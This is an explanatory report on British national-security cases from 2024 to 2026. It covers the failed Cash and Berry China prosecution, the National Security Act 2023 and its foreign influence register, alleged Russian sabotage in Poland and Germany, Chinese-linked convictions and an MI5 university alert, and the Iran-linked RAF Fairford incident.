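### The collapse of the Cash and Berry case

In April 2024 prosecutors charged Christopher Cash, a parliamentary researcher, and Christopher Berry, a teacher who had worked in China, over allegations that they had passed information to a Chinese intelligence agent. Prosecutors dropped the case in September 2025. The BBC's *Chief prosecutor says top official would not call China an enemy* notes that both men always denied wrongdoing and that the court cleared them.

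The alleged offences dated from December 2021 to February 2023. The National Security Act came into force in December 2023 and did not apply to earlier conduct, so prosecutors had to use the Official Secrets Act 1911. They needed to prove that the men had acted for a purpose prejudicial to the safety or interests of the state, and that the information was at least potentially useful to "an enemy". Much of it would have been useful only to China, so they had to show that China was an enemy.

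The 1911 Act did not define "enemy". In 1913 a court held that it included a country with which Britain might one day be at war. Prosecutors sought a wider meaning in the case against Roussev and the other Bulgarians, and in 2024 the trial judge, and then the Court of Appeal, held that an enemy could be a state that posed a current threat to Britain's national security. This was easy to show for Russia, because the Deputy National Security Adviser, a senior civil servant, had described it in evidence as the most acute threat.

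The same official was the main witness on China, but he would not go as far. His first statement said that Chinese intelligence services carried out large-scale spying that harmed British interests. Parkinson (2025), the Director of Public Prosecutions, later told four parliamentary committee chairs that in June 2024 prosecutors had asked for a statement on whether China had posed an "active threat" to national security at the relevant time. Over the next 14 months they received two more statements, neither of which said that it had. He said prosecutors had considered the phrase "active espionage threat" but decided it was not enough by itself.

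In August 2025 the official told prosecutors that, if asked in court, he would accept that China was not an enemy in the ordinary meaning of the word. In September he confirmed that he would not call China an active threat, because successive governments had declined to do so. Prosecutors thought they could not solve the problem by calling another witness, because they would be asking one representative of the Crown to contradict another. On 15 September they offered no evidence, which formally ended the case.

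Some MPs suspected that ministers or officials had sabotaged the prosecution to protect relations with China. Parliament's Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy investigated and found no evidence of improper influence. *Espionage cases and the Official Secrets Acts* contains its conclusions and the government's replies. The official had understood that he could speak only in line with government policy at the time, while prosecutors wanted to know whether China was in fact a threat. The committee was surprised that prosecutors considered the evidence too weak to put before a jury, because it thought the range of threats in the official's statements plainly added up to an active threat.

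Parkinson seems to have been right about the state of the case in September 2025. The defence would certainly have asked the government's witness whether China was an enemy, and his answer would probably have ended the trial. The committee's criticism is stronger for the period before that. Prosecutors had known since June 2024 what they needed the witness to say, but took more than a year to establish that he would not say it.

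The official's caution is also hard to reconcile with MI5's public statements. In July 2022, midway through the period covered by the charges, McCallum said the Chinese Communist Party's activities posed the "most game-changing strategic challenge" to Britain. He said "challenge" rather than "threat", and the case came to depend on that kind of distinction.

The case failed over how to describe China, not over what the two men had done, and the evidence never went before a jury. It therefore does not show that China ran spies in Parliament or that MI5 was wrong about China.

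### What the National Security Act 2023 changed

The legal blogger obiterj (2025) notes that the Law Commission, which advises on reforming the law, recommended in 2020 that Parliament replace the word "enemy" with "foreign power". The National Security Act 2023 made that change. Prosecutors no longer have to show that a country is hostile to Britain, and the new term covers allies as well as Russia.

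For many of the new offences, prosecutors must instead satisfy the "foreign power condition". They usually do this by proving that the defendant acted for or on behalf of a foreign power and knew it, or ought reasonably to have known it from the facts available to him. A defendant who intended to benefit a foreign power can also meet the condition, even if nobody in that country asked him to act.

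The table lists the main offences. In it, "harmful purpose" means a purpose that the person knew, or should have known, would damage Britain's safety or interests.

| Offence | What prosecutors must prove | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining or disclosing protected information | The information was restricted, or one would expect it to be, for national safety or interests; harmful purpose; foreign power condition | Life |
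| Obtaining or disclosing trade secrets | The information was commercially valuable and not generally known; the person had no permission and knew or should have known it; foreign power condition | 14 years |
| Assisting a foreign intelligence service | The person meant to give material help to its UK-related activities, or knew or should have known that the conduct was likely to | 14 years |
| Entering or approaching a prohibited place, such as a military base | Harmful purpose | 14 years |
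| Sabotage | Deliberate or reckless damage to an asset; harmful purpose; foreign power condition | Life |
| Foreign interference | Coercion, deception or other specified misconduct, intended to have an effect such as interfering with voting or free speech; foreign power condition | 14 years |
| Preparatory conduct | Preparing for certain other offences under the Act, or for serious violence on behalf of a foreign power | Life |

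The preparatory offence is especially useful against proxies, because the police can step in before anyone gets hurt. Earl admitted this offence over the Mayfair plan. The offence of assisting a foreign intelligence service can cover any kind of help, including goods, services or money, and prosecutors need not identify which service received it. Earl was also charged with this offence but denied it, and the Central Criminal Court left the charge on file when it sentenced him for the others.

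It is harder to say whether the Act would have saved the Cash and Berry case. The Attorney General had "no doubt" that it would have gone to trial under the new law, and he was probably right, since nobody disputes that China is a foreign power. But prosecutors might still have needed an official to say that a particular Chinese contact worked for an intelligence service, or that passing on the information had harmed British interests. The joint committee warned that diplomatic worries could make officials reluctant to say these things too. The government agreed that the Act had not removed every risk and promised new guidance for official witnesses. The conviction of Yuen and Wai in 2026 shows that a China-related case can succeed under the Act.

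Jonathan Hall, a barrister, became the Act's first independent reviewer in February 2024. His first annual report on it came out in December 2025, according to *Welcome to the Independent Reviewer’s website*. In 2026 Parliament added a power to ban support for state bodies and their proxies, and ministers first used it against the IRGC and two other groups, according to *First groups designated as threat to national security* (2026).

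### The Foreign Influence Registration Scheme

The 2023 Act also created the Foreign Influence Registration Scheme, a register of people and organisations working in Britain for foreign governments. It opened on 1 July 2025 and has two tiers. The political influence tier applies to every foreign power but covers only attempts to influence British politics. The enhanced tier applies to a few states and state-controlled bodies that ministers consider more dangerous and normally covers any activity in the United Kingdom, including business and research.

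The Home Office's *Guidance on the Foreign Influence Registration Scheme* (2025) sets out when someone must register under the enhanced tier. A person must register if they have a formal or informal arrangement with a listed foreign power or body that includes a direction to do something in the United Kingdom, unless an exemption applies, such as those for diplomats and for lawyers providing legal services. A direction is an instruction the person must follow, and a polite request counts if payment depends on complying. A grant that the recipient may spend freely does not count. The person must register within ten days and before starting the work.

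Suppose the Russian government pays a consultant in London to write a report on the British energy market. The consultant would normally have to register, even if all the information is public and the report harms nobody. Registering is not an admission of wrongdoing, and the work can go ahead. Most entries under the enhanced tier do not appear on the public register, but the government can see them.

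Few spies are likely to register. The scheme is useful against them mainly because failing to register is a crime that prosecutors can prove without showing that the person obtained secrets or had a harmful purpose. Sims reports that people who work undeclared for Russia or Iran have faced up to five years in prison since a three-month grace period ended on 1 October 2025. The scheme does little to deter someone like Rose, who did not know he was working for Russia and already risked a much longer sentence for arson.

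Ministers chose Iran as the first state for the enhanced tier in March 2025 and added Russia in April. Meduza's *U.K. adds Russia to 'enhanced tier' of threats* (2025) quotes Jarvis giving the use of a nerve agent in Salisbury, espionage, arson and cyber-attacks as reasons. China was not on the list, although MI5 had been warning about it for years. Ministers had to weigh trade and diplomacy as well as security, and McCallum said in October 2025 that there were good security reasons to keep a substantive relationship with China.

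Because China was left off the enhanced tier, the consultant would not have to register the same report if the client were the Chinese government, unless it was part of an attempt to influence British politics. Listing the Chinese government would not automatically cover the companies it owns, because ministers have to name each of those separately. Russia and Iran were still the only countries on the enhanced tier in March 2026, when the law firm DLA Piper (2026) reported that the British government was considering adding certain Chinese state-owned entities.

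## Russia and China in 2026

McCallum's examples for Russia were two attacks abroad and a criminal charge in Britain. For China, he cited a criminal conviction and a warning MI5 had issued two weeks earlier. The public evidence for these five examples ranges from a jury's verdict to MI5's statements alone.

### The cyber-attack on Polish energy

McCallum appears to have meant an attack on 29 December 2025, during snow and hard frost in Poland. CERT Polska, the national cyber incident team, said hackers hit more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a heat and power plant with almost half a million customers.

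The hackers reached the wind and solar farms through security devices connected to the internet, some of which let users log in with only a password. They damaged the controllers that allow the grid operator to monitor the sites remotely. The operator lost contact with the farms, but the farms kept generating electricity. At the heat and power plant, the hackers had been inside the network for months before they tried to erase its data. Security software stopped them, and the heating stayed on. CERT Polska compared the attack to arson because its only purpose was to destroy.

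The Polish Prime Minister, Donald Tusk, said in January that the evidence pointed to groups linked directly to the Russian services. Specialists disagreed about which service. CERT Polska found that the attackers' servers matched those of a hacking group that Western governments link to the FSB. ESET, a Slovak security company, attributed the destructive software with medium confidence to Sandworm, a GRU unit that had cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine in 2015 and 2016. Neither finding is conclusive, because a skilled attacker can imitate another group's code or use its servers. But the case against Russia is stronger than the case against either service, because both findings point to Russia and they rest on different evidence. Russia denies carrying out hostile acts in Western countries.

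The attack failed to cut off anyone's heat or light, but the hackers got far by exploiting ordinary weaknesses. Horne has complained of the same problem in Britain, and RUSI quotes him as saying that many significant incidents are still possible "because the fundamentals are not in place".

### The drone at Leipzig/Halle Airport

On the evening of 4 August 2026, a drone carrying explosives was found near a Ukrainian plane at Leipzig/Halle, one of Germany's main cargo airports. Specialists defused the device, and the airport stopped flights overnight. Antonov Airlines, a Ukrainian cargo carrier, has been based in Leipzig since Russia's 2022 invasion.

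Germany's federal prosecutor took over the case two days later. According to Express' *Drohne in Leipzig* (2026), the prosecutor said the drone carried professional explosive and a detonator. The suspected offences were dangerous interference with air traffic and attempting to cause an explosion. The prosecutor also believed that a cargo plane flying near the airport had collided with another drone. According to *Drohne am Flughafen* (2026), German media reported later in August that investigators had found a second drone with explosives.

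In July 2024, a parcel containing an incendiary device had caught fire at the airport's freight hub before it was loaded onto a plane. Within days, a similar parcel burned at a warehouse in Birmingham, England. Lithuanian prosecutors later blamed the GRU for the parcels. Grieshaber and Moulson (2026), in *What to know as Germany investigates an explosive drone*, described the August incident as possibly the airport's second narrow escape in just over two years.

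On 1 September the German government formally blamed Russia for the attempted drone attack at Leipzig airport. The interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, said the attempt fitted a known pattern of Russian hybrid operations, according to Associated Press' *Germany blames Russia for last month's attempted drone attack at Leipzig airport* (2026). The foreign minister, Johann Wadephul, announced Germany would close the Russian consulate in Bonn from 18 September and end the contract under which a Russian cultural centre operates in Berlin. Moscow called the accusation "entirely fabricated".

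Investigators have the drone and the explosive, so there is little doubt that someone attempted a bombing. The public evidence that Russia was behind it is thinner. Dobrindt cited a pattern, which can show that the attack fits Russia's behaviour but not that Russia was responsible. He also gave no probability or confidence rating of the kind British analysts use. *Russischer Geheimdienst soll hinter Anschlagsversuch stecken* (2026) relays a claim in the newspaper Bild, attributed to unnamed security sources, that a Russian intelligence service was responsible.

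Germany's conclusion still deserves considerable weight. Its government had four weeks of police work behind it and had reason to be careful, because it knew that closing a consulate would invite retaliation. Germany also has its own intelligence services, so its view adds something to MI5's, although the two countries share information. As of December, the attribution was still a government's judgement that no court had tested.

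McCallum described the incident as an attempt to destroy a cargo plane. That is a reasonable inference from where the drone was found, but in an early statement the prosecutor described it more broadly as a serious attack on transport and logistics infrastructure.

### The charge over the Swindon drone factory

The British case is the least developed of the three. In September 2026 the authorities charged a man under the National Security Act over an alleged plan to sabotage a drone factory in Swindon. McCallum mentioned the charge while discussing Russia, but the sentence CNN quotes does not name a state. Companies that supply drones to Ukraine have set up in the town, which would give Russia a motive.

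If prosecutors are relying on the Act's offence of preparatory conduct, they will have to show that the man was preparing to commit sabotage as the Act defines it, including the harmful purpose and the link to a foreign power. They would not have to identify the officer who gave the orders or show that the plan would have worked.

By early December 2026, less than three months had passed since the charge, and such cases take a long time. Dylan Earl was sentenced eighteen months after his arrest over the Leyton warehouse fire. Until a court reaches a verdict, the Swindon case does not show that Russia tried to sabotage a British factory.

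### Is Russia acting from weakness?

McCallum called Russia "aggressor number one" but said it was not behaving like "a great power with the strategic upper hand". His reasons were that Russia had lost about 1,000 officials from its embassies and was having to hire criminals, and that it was doing badly in Ukraine. The Jerusalem Post's *UK spy chief* quotes him as saying it was "no accident" that Russia was trying to unsettle other European countries while its military progress was "minimal and horrifically costly".

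In *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 5 December 2026*, Metreweli (2026) told a conference in Qatar that Russia had taken just 0.3 per cent of Ukraine that year and in some months had lost more ground than it gained. She put Russian casualties since 2022 at more than 1.6 million, including over 600,000 dead, and said another 50,000 soldiers were killed or wounded every month.

Ukraine covers about 604,000 square kilometres, so 0.3 per cent is roughly 1,800 square kilometres, a little more than the area of Greater London. If Russia lost 50,000 soldiers a month from January to November, about 300 were killed or wounded for each square kilometre it gained. The casualty figures are estimates by a government that supports Ukraine, but "minimal and horrifically costly" would be a fair description even if the true figures were half as high.

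It is harder to show that failure in Ukraine causes the sabotage elsewhere. Metreweli made the same connection as McCallum, saying that Russia had responded to frustration at the front by attacking Ukrainian civilians and trying to deter Ukraine's supporters. The targets fit this explanation. The Leyton warehouse sent goods to Ukraine, Poland is the main route for Western military aid, and the Leipzig drone was found beside a Ukrainian plane.

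But Russia was also willing to carry out hostile acts in Britain when it was not bogged down in a war, as when Litvinenko was poisoned in 2006 and when GRU officers took a nerve agent to Salisbury in 2018. Weakness may explain why Russia now targets Ukraine's suppliers and often uses amateurs, but it does not explain why Russia is prepared to attack people and property in other countries. If the war ended, the attacks on aid warehouses might stop while the attacks on exiles continued.

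The expulsions seem to have damaged Russia's ability to run trained officers in Western capitals much more than its ability to do harm from a distance. The hackers who spent months inside a Polish power plant did not need an embassy or a petty criminal. If Germany is right about Leipzig, Russia could also get a drone with professional explosive into one of Europe's busiest cargo airports, a much more sophisticated operation than paying someone to pour petrol over a warehouse.

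*The U.K.'s top spy says the window to stay ahead of China* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports a May speech in which Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, warned of a "narrowing window for the U.K. and allies to stay ahead". Her emphasis differs from McCallum's and is less reassuring, but the two views are compatible, because a country can lose soldiers in Ukraine and improve its hackers at the same time.

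In his November *Chief of Defence Intelligence speech at Cambridge Intelligence Seminar*, Jones (2026) described "increasing sabotage" and gave the example of an attempted attack in Estonia the previous weekend. He also said that some drone incursions "may or may not be an accident", a doubt that did not arise with McCallum's examples. *UK spy chief sees European miscalculation as likeliest cause of conflict* (Harding, 2026) reports that Jones thought Russia did not "actively seek" war with NATO and that a war would most likely start through miscalculation.

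In the Cambridge speech, Jones told a story about how badly states can misread each other. In the early 1980s, KGB officers in London had to count the lights left on at night in the Ministry of Defence, on the theory that a busy building meant a coming attack on the Soviet Union. Metreweli also worried about miscalculation. She said hostile acts short of war had no established rules, so governments struggled to know when and how to respond.

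Some analysts outside government think Russia is doing more than lashing out. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, argued in October 2025 that Russia had begun "Phase Zero", meaning that its covert attacks on Europe were preparation for a possible later war with NATO. On that reading, the sabotage is military reconnaissance and intimidation, and it could increase if Russia's position in Ukraine improved, whereas McCallum's reading suggests it could decrease.

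The publicly known attacks fit both theories, because a frustrated state and one preparing for war would both want to test airport security and find weak points in a power grid. Jones's judgement counts against the idea that Russia has already decided on war, but not against the idea that it wants to be ready for one. McCallum also had reasons to stress Russia's weakness whether or not Russia is weak. Doing so reassures the public and tells potential recruits that they would be working for the losing side.

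McCallum called Russia "aggressor number one" but did not say what measure he used. Russia is a natural choice if the measure is violence and sabotage across Europe. The cases he cited support the ranking much less well for Britain alone. He reported more than 50 arrests over Iran-linked operations in the past year, while his only British example for Russia was the Swindon charge. MI5 may well know of other Russian plots in Britain.

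### The first convictions linked to China

McCallum said that a case earlier in 2026 had produced the "first ever convictions for national security offences" connected to Beijing. He was referring to the convictions of Bill Yuen and Peter Wai in May for assisting Hong Kong's police.

Yuen was office manager of the Hong Kong Economic and Trade Office in London, which represents the territory's government. Wai was an officer in the UK Border Force. Police charged them in May 2024 with assisting a foreign intelligence service, and with foreign interference over an alleged forced entry into a home. A third defendant, Matthew Trickett, a former Royal Marine, was found dead in a park shortly after his first court appearance. The Chinese embassy accused Britain of fabricating the case.

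Under the 2023 Act, a "foreign intelligence service" is any body whose functions include intelligence work for a foreign power, which can include a police force. Prosecutors therefore did not have to connect the men to the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's civilian intelligence service. The verdict is strong evidence that the pair helped Hong Kong's police operate in Britain, but much weaker evidence about who in Beijing, if anyone, approved the work.

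These were the first such convictions mainly because the law had changed. Before December 2023, prosecutors had to rely on the Official Secrets Act 1911, which required them to prove that China was an "enemy". The Cash and Berry case collapsed over that requirement. The Act was also poorly suited to this kind of conduct because it dealt with information useful to an enemy, and an exile's home address or daily routine is not obviously a state secret. China may have been doing such things in Britain for decades without anyone being convicted.

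### MI5's alert to universities

On 30 September 2026 MI5 published an Espionage Alert about the China General Technology Research Institute (CGTRI). AsiaOne's *UK accuses China of using academics to spy on AI* (2026) quotes MI5's claim that the institute's "primary purpose" was to fund research that improved the MSS's technical ability to spy. More than 100 academics in Britain had contributed to projects the institute funded, on subjects including AI, cybersecurity, covert communications and steganography (hiding a message inside an ordinary file or object).

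This spying allegation is unusual because nobody had to steal anything. Suppose a computer scientist in Britain works with a Chinese university on ways to hide data in photographs, and they publish a paper. The work is legal and anyone can read the results. If MI5 is right, the institute chose and paid for the project because the MSS wanted better ways for its agents to send messages. The scientist in Britain might never have heard of the institute, since the money could have come through the Chinese university.

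MI5 accepted that many of the academics had acted in good faith. The 100 figure therefore covers people whose work may have helped the MSS, not people MI5 suspects of spying.

The alert also changed the academics' legal position. Stan (2026), in *‘Imaginary and purely fabricated’*, notes that it drew attention to two offences in the National Security Act. One is assisting a foreign intelligence service, which Yuen and Wai were convicted of. It covers people who ought to have known they were helping as well as those who knew. The other is obtaining a material benefit from a foreign intelligence service. In the Leyton case, Jake Reeves pleaded guilty to a version of that offence, agreeing to accept money.

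Before 30 September, an academic could plausibly have claimed to have no way of knowing who was behind the institute. Wonkhe's *Espionage alert sees MI5 take an interest in Chinese research collaboration* (2026) points out that anyone doing research with the institute's support should now know about the link. A private warning to a vice-chancellor could not have achieved that. MI5 said it had never before independently published an alert to the public. Its earlier warnings about Christine Lee and the online recruiters went to Parliament.

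The threat of prosecution works only if academics can find out where their money comes from. Britain has no national database of international research collaborations, as Wonkhe notes, and the original source of a foreign partner's funding is often very hard to trace. Jarvis wrote to every university head asking them to make sure staff ended any relationship with the institute. A university that wants to comply may have to ask a Chinese partner about its funders and trust the answer.

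Outsiders can check part of MI5's claim because researchers usually name their funders in their papers. Anyone could search for the institute and count the British co-authors, though this would miss money that came through another body. It is much harder to show that the institute works for the MSS, so the public has to rely largely on MI5 for that. The embassy called the allegations "imaginary and purely fabricated" and said Britain was undermining educational exchanges. The alert was an accusation rather than a criminal charge, and had led to no publicly known prosecution by December.

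### What the denials are worth

The Russian and Chinese governments deny nearly all the accusations against them. When Britain and its four closest intelligence partners warned in June 2026 that Chinese spies were recruiting people through online job sites, the Chinese embassy called the warning "entirely fabricated". Moscow used the same words about Leipzig a few months later.

These denials should barely change anyone's estimate of who was responsible, and they are not a sign of guilt, because a state would deny ordering an attack whether or not it had done so. A specific rebuttal would be more useful. For example, China could publish the institute's accounts or explain who appoints its directors.

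### Why one caseload figure hides the difference

Russian sabotage and Chinese espionage do different kinds of harm. A fire or an explosion is obvious and can kill people within minutes. The damage from espionage may take years to appear, as when a weapon no longer works as expected or a company loses its market to a copy, and the victim may never discover the spying. However, Russia also spies and spreads propaganda, and Yuen and Wai helped Hong Kong's police frighten people, which is closer to Russia's treatment of its exiles than to stealing research.

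Sabotage and espionage also add to MI5's caseload differently, because the number of cases open at any time depends on how long each lasts as well as how many MI5 opens. Suppose MI5 opened ten of each every month. If a sabotage case lasted three months, because the police had to make arrests quickly, about 30 would be open at once. If an espionage case lasted three years, about 360 would be open, making up more than nine-tenths of the combined caseload.

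These numbers are invented, and real sabotage inquiries can also run for a long time, but longer investigations do raise the number of cases open at once. A country that spies patiently could account for most of MI5's open cases while another country did most of the violence. The caseload could also rise because investigations were taking longer. It is also unclear how MI5 would count the university alert, which could be a single case about one institute or more than 100 cases about individual academics.

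McCallum gave one growth figure for all state threats and did not break it down by country or type of activity. The figure therefore does not show whether the growth came mostly from arson, espionage or threats to exiles, each of which would call for a different response. More arson would justify guarding warehouses and airports, while more espionage would justify checking research partners and job offers.

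## Iran in 2026: arrests, military sites and RAF Fairford

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. In March Britain allowed American bombers to fly "defensive operations" against Iran from RAF Fairford, an airbase about 90 miles west of London. Their targets included missile sites that threatened ships in the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow sea route out of the Persian Gulf, according to i24NEWS's *Five men arrested near RAF Fairford in 'major incident'* (2026).

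The war gave Iran a military reason to act in Britain, where it had previously targeted mostly exiles, journalists and Jewish or Israeli people. Bombers flying from England were hitting Iranian territory, and grounding them would help Iran's armed forces.

American prosecutors believe that Iran's allies had already responded to the war by plotting against Jews. In June Mohammad al-Saadi pleaded not guilty to planning at least 18 retaliatory attacks in Europe, according to ABC News' *US charges 3 men with plotting terror attacks* (2026). Prosecutors describe him as a commander in Kata'ib Hizballah, an Iranian-backed Iraqi militia. It is unclear how many of the alleged attacks were meant for Britain.

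Earlier in the year, propaganda videos appeared online suggesting that a drone had attacked the Israeli embassy with a chemical weapon. The government attributed the rise in the terrorism threat level after the Golders Green stabbing in April mainly to home-grown terrorism, so the rise is not evidence that Iran ordered the stabbing.

### More than 50 arrests

McCallum said in October that Iran-linked operations had led to more than 50 arrests in Britain over the past year. He does not appear to have said how many of those arrested had been charged or convicted. Many of the operations had been aimed at Jewish communities, according to Reuters, but no more precise figure is public, nor is a breakdown of how many targeted synagogues, schools or individuals. McCallum also mentioned Iran's opponents, Iranian media organisations, Israeli interests and military sites as targets, again without numbers.

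The number of arrests is also a poor guide to the number of plots, since fifty arrests could come from fifty small operations or fewer than ten large ones. The police had arrested seven people over Fairford by the time McCallum spoke. If his figure includes them, that one incident could account for up to a seventh of it. The police later arrested an eighth person and re-arrested two of the original suspects, bringing the total for the incident to at least ten arrests.

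The arrest figure also does not show whether Iranian activity had increased. In October 2025 McCallum said that MI5 had tracked more than 20 potentially lethal plots in a year. The figure published a year later was for arrests, and there is no reliable way to convert one into the other. After the war began, the police may also have been quicker to arrest people they would previously have kept watching.

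Fairford is one case where the outcome of the arrests is public. By 20 November, prosecutors had charged two of the eight people arrested. The same rate across all 50 arrests would mean about a dozen people charged, but this estimate is weak because the other six people in the Fairford case were still under investigation.

### The vans near the airbase

The Jewish Chronicle's *RAF Fairford ‘plot co-ordinated by handler working on behalf of Iran’* (2026) reports the prosecution's allegations from a hearing on 27 October. Prosecutors allege that Nouman Essghir, a 24-year-old Londoner, filmed the perimeter of the base on 22 August for a handler known as Ali. The police think Ali is abroad and was working for Iran. Mohmed Abdulkarim, also 24 and from London, allegedly acted as Ali's intermediary, bought equipment and received several payments totalling around £70,000.

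In the early hours of Sunday 27 September, five men, including Essghir, took three white vans to the area around the base. According to prosecutors, the organiser told them by phone to park and walk away. Soon afterwards they received a message warning that the vans contained a bomb, and one of the five rang the police.

A farmer also called after she saw the vans and a group of "hooded and masked men" running into a field, according to Reuters' *Explainer-Suspected plot to attack UK's Fairford airbase, used by US* (2026). Armed officers arrested the five near the village of Whelford, about a mile from the base, and evacuated nearby homes while army bomb-disposal experts examined the vans.

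The police found no explosives. Each van held a metal oil drum, and two of the drums contained petrol. The police also found plastic water butts and dashcams that could connect to the internet.

The police first held the men on suspicion of explosives offences and then on suspicion of preparing a terrorist act. They released all five on bail on Monday 28 September. The men were British, in their twenties and from London, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Suspects in alleged RAF Fairford terror plot are all British nationals* (2026).

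On 1 October police arrested a British-Iranian man on suspicion of preparing terrorist acts. *Iranian-British national arrested over suspected RAF Fairford plot* (Jaffa, 2026) reports that they also questioned a 26-year-old British man and searched two properties in Westminster. Vicki Evans, senior national coordinator for counter-terrorism policing, said detectives were considering "possible foreign state involvement". American politicians were less cautious. President Donald Trump said the plotters had planned "big damage", and Secretary of State Marco Rubio pointed to the "hands of a foreign actor".

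The purpose of the vans is still unclear. Petrol in vehicles parked outside the fence could have caused a serious fire but would have posed little danger to the aircraft inside. The dashcams and the false bomb warning would fit a plan to cause panic and film it. So would the embassy videos, which the court heard might also be connected to Ali. But the drivers may have known only part of the plan, and the trial could produce evidence of something more destructive.

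### The bombers leave

Over the weekend of 3 and 4 October, the US Air Force sent all its bombers at Fairford back to the United States. Trump told reporters the next day that he had not wanted to tempt "the enemy" by keeping them there. British officials would not comment on reports that the real worry was a drone attack (Kirka, 2026, *UK arrest 2 Latvians inside perimeter of RAF base*). The vans clearly prompted the withdrawal, but the Americans may also have had intelligence about a different danger.

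In mid-November the United States removed aircraft from a second British airbase. The Jerusalem Post's *Two men charged in Iran-linked RAF Fairford incident to stand trial* attributes the move to security issues but does not name the base or connect the decision to Iran.

These withdrawals are probably the war's clearest effect on British security. The United States could still bomb Iran from elsewhere, but it had decided that its bombers were not safe enough at an airbase in southern England, thousands of miles from the fighting.

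### Charges in London and New York

On 20 October the police re-arrested Essghir and the dual national they had first detained on 1 October. A week later prosecutors charged Essghir and Abdulkarim under the National Security Act 2023. The table shows the status of everyone publicly known to be under investigation or charged over Fairford, as of the most recent court hearing on 20 November.

| Person | Alleged role | Legal position |
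|---|---|---|
| Mohmed Abdulkarim | Intermediary for Ali | Charged with assisting a foreign intelligence service; given bail in October |
| Nouman Essghir | Filmed the base in August; one of the five men at the scene | Charged with approaching a prohibited place for a harmful purpose; sent to prison in October to await trial |
| Four other men at the scene | Took the vans to Fairford | On police bail, no charge |
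| Two others | Not public | On police bail, no charge |
| Mohammad al-Saadi | Helped coordinate the plot from an American jail | Charged in the United States; in custody |
| Mohsen Mohajeri and Mohammad Ali al-Hassani | Plotted with al-Saadi | Charged in the United States; not in custody |

Lawyers for Essghir and Abdulkarim said both were likely to plead not guilty. Mrs Justice Cheema-Grubb, who sentenced the Leyton arsonists, set the trial for 22 November 2027, nearly 14 months after the incident. The police were still investigating in December 2026, and little more evidence is likely to become public before the trial because publicity could prejudice a jury.

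The British charges are narrower than early talk of a bomb plot suggested, and neither man faces a terrorism or explosives charge. Nobody in Britain has been charged with taking the vans to the base; the case against Essghir concerns the filming five weeks earlier. Burke's *Two men charged after suspected terror plot at RAF Fairford* reproduces the wording of both charges. Prosecutors could convict Essghir by proving that he was near the base on 22 August for a purpose he knew, or should have known, would harm Britain's safety or interests. They would not have to show that any foreign state was involved.

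The case against Abdulkarim should reveal more about Iran. To convict him, a jury would have to be sure that his conduct was likely to give material help to a foreign intelligence service, and that he knew this or should have known it. Ali's link to Iran will therefore probably be central to the trial. Prosecutors have said that Ali acted in Iran's interests, but they have not made public how they know. The money may be the best evidence if investigators can trace it. The sum was more than ten times what Dylan Earl said he received for the Leyton fire, which suggests that whoever paid it had a lot to spend.

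News outlets disagree about which defendant has Iranian nationality. Associated Press' *2 men charged with UK national security offenses over incident* (2026) identifies Abdulkarim as the dual national, while The Jerusalem Post identifies Essghir. The discrepancy matters little, because dual nationality would not show that either man worked for Iran.

American prosecutors have accused the Iranian state more directly. On 10 November prosecutors in New York charged al-Saadi, Mohajeri and al-Hassani with plotting the attack on Fairford and nearly 20 others on Jewish communities in Europe and the United States. They allege that the three used contacts in Britain and worked for a network that included the IRGC and Kata'ib Hizballah. Al-Saadi was arrested in the spring, but prosecutors say he kept coordinating with the others in the days before the Fairford incident and used coded language with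 relatives to direct money to potential attackers.

This adds to the British account because some of the evidence comes from al-Saadi's communications in an American jail, which the British police would not have collected. But a jury has yet to decide what the alleged code meant. The United States was also at war with Iran, so its government had an interest in blaming Tehran. It is not publicly clear how the three men are connected to Ali, or whether he is one of them.

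### The arrests at RAF Molesworth

Eleven days after the Fairford incident, the police arrested two Latvian men inside the perimeter of RAF Molesworth, about 70 miles north of London. The US Air Force runs the base, which houses a NATO intelligence centre and intelligence staff from the American military command for Africa.

At about 10pm on Wednesday 7 October, officers began investigating an abandoned vehicle near the edge of the base. They later found a small hole in the fence. At about 2am they arrested the men, who were 32 and 36 and lived in Britain, on suspicion of trespass and criminal damage. The police then re-arrested them on suspicion of entering a prohibited place for a purpose harmful to Britain, the same type of offence that Essghir faces. Turner (2026), in *Commander Helen Flanagan details bail for 2 at RAF Molesworth*, reports that the police released both men on bail and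 carried out two searches in the Peterborough area.

Flanagan, the head of counter-terrorism policing in London, said nothing suggested a connection with Fairford and that her officers were keeping an open mind about the motive. No evidence of a link to Fairford or Iran appears to have become public since.

The timing is weak evidence of a connection. After Fairford, guards at every American base in Britain were presumably more alert, and a hole in a fence was more likely to make the news. The NATO intelligence centre at Molesworth would also interest Russia at least as much as Iran, and on the day of the arrests a member of the Royal Navy appeared in court accused of trying to send sensitive information to Russia. The two men may also have had no connection to any state.

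### "Almost certainly" or "highly likely"?

One news report quotes Burnham as saying the IRGC had "almost certainly" directed the plot. Another, from 12 October, quotes him as saying Tehran was "highly likely" to be behind it. On the scale British analysts use, "almost certain" means a probability of at least 95 per cent and "highly likely" means 80 to 90 per cent.

The two statements also make different claims. If the IRGC directed the plot, then Iran was behind it, so it would be inconsistent to be 95 per cent sure of the first claim and only 85 per cent sure of the second. Either the assessment changed between the two statements or one of the terms was used imprecisely.

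The lower figure is safer to use. *Two men charged with national security offenses following RAF Fairford incident* (Xinhua, 2026) also gives the British position as "highly likely". Iran could also have been responsible in several ways without the IRGC directing the plot. For example, Kata'ib Hizballah might have planned it with Iranian money, or another Iranian agency might have hired Ali. By 20 November The Jerusalem Post was summarising the view of Burnham and the police as "likely", which would mean only 55 to 75 per cent on the official scale. That was probably a journalist's shorthand rather than a change in their view.

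Iran's ambassador to Britain denied that Iran was involved, and Tehran called the claim a "sordid plot to advance the anti-Iran campaign". Iran also denies any other hostile activity in Britain. No public evidence supports the suggestion that someone invented the plot to discredit Iran. Iran had an obvious motive, and the Fairford plot resembles earlier operations in which it allegedly hired criminals. On the public evidence, Iranian involvement is the best explanation, but the case for it depends on the identity of a man who has not appeared in court.

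### Harder targets, limited means

McCallum said on 13 October that he could not discuss Fairford because of the investigation, but he called the incident "not unique" and presented it as part of a major shift that year in "Iranian ambitions to come at harder targets, like military sites". According to The Jerusalem Post, he said there had been other examples in Britain and around the world, but he does not seem to have named them. It would be a mistake to assume he meant Molesworth, given what the police had said about it five days earlier. The public evidence for the shift within Britain is therefore mainly one incident that no jury has yet considered, though the war makes such a shift plausible.

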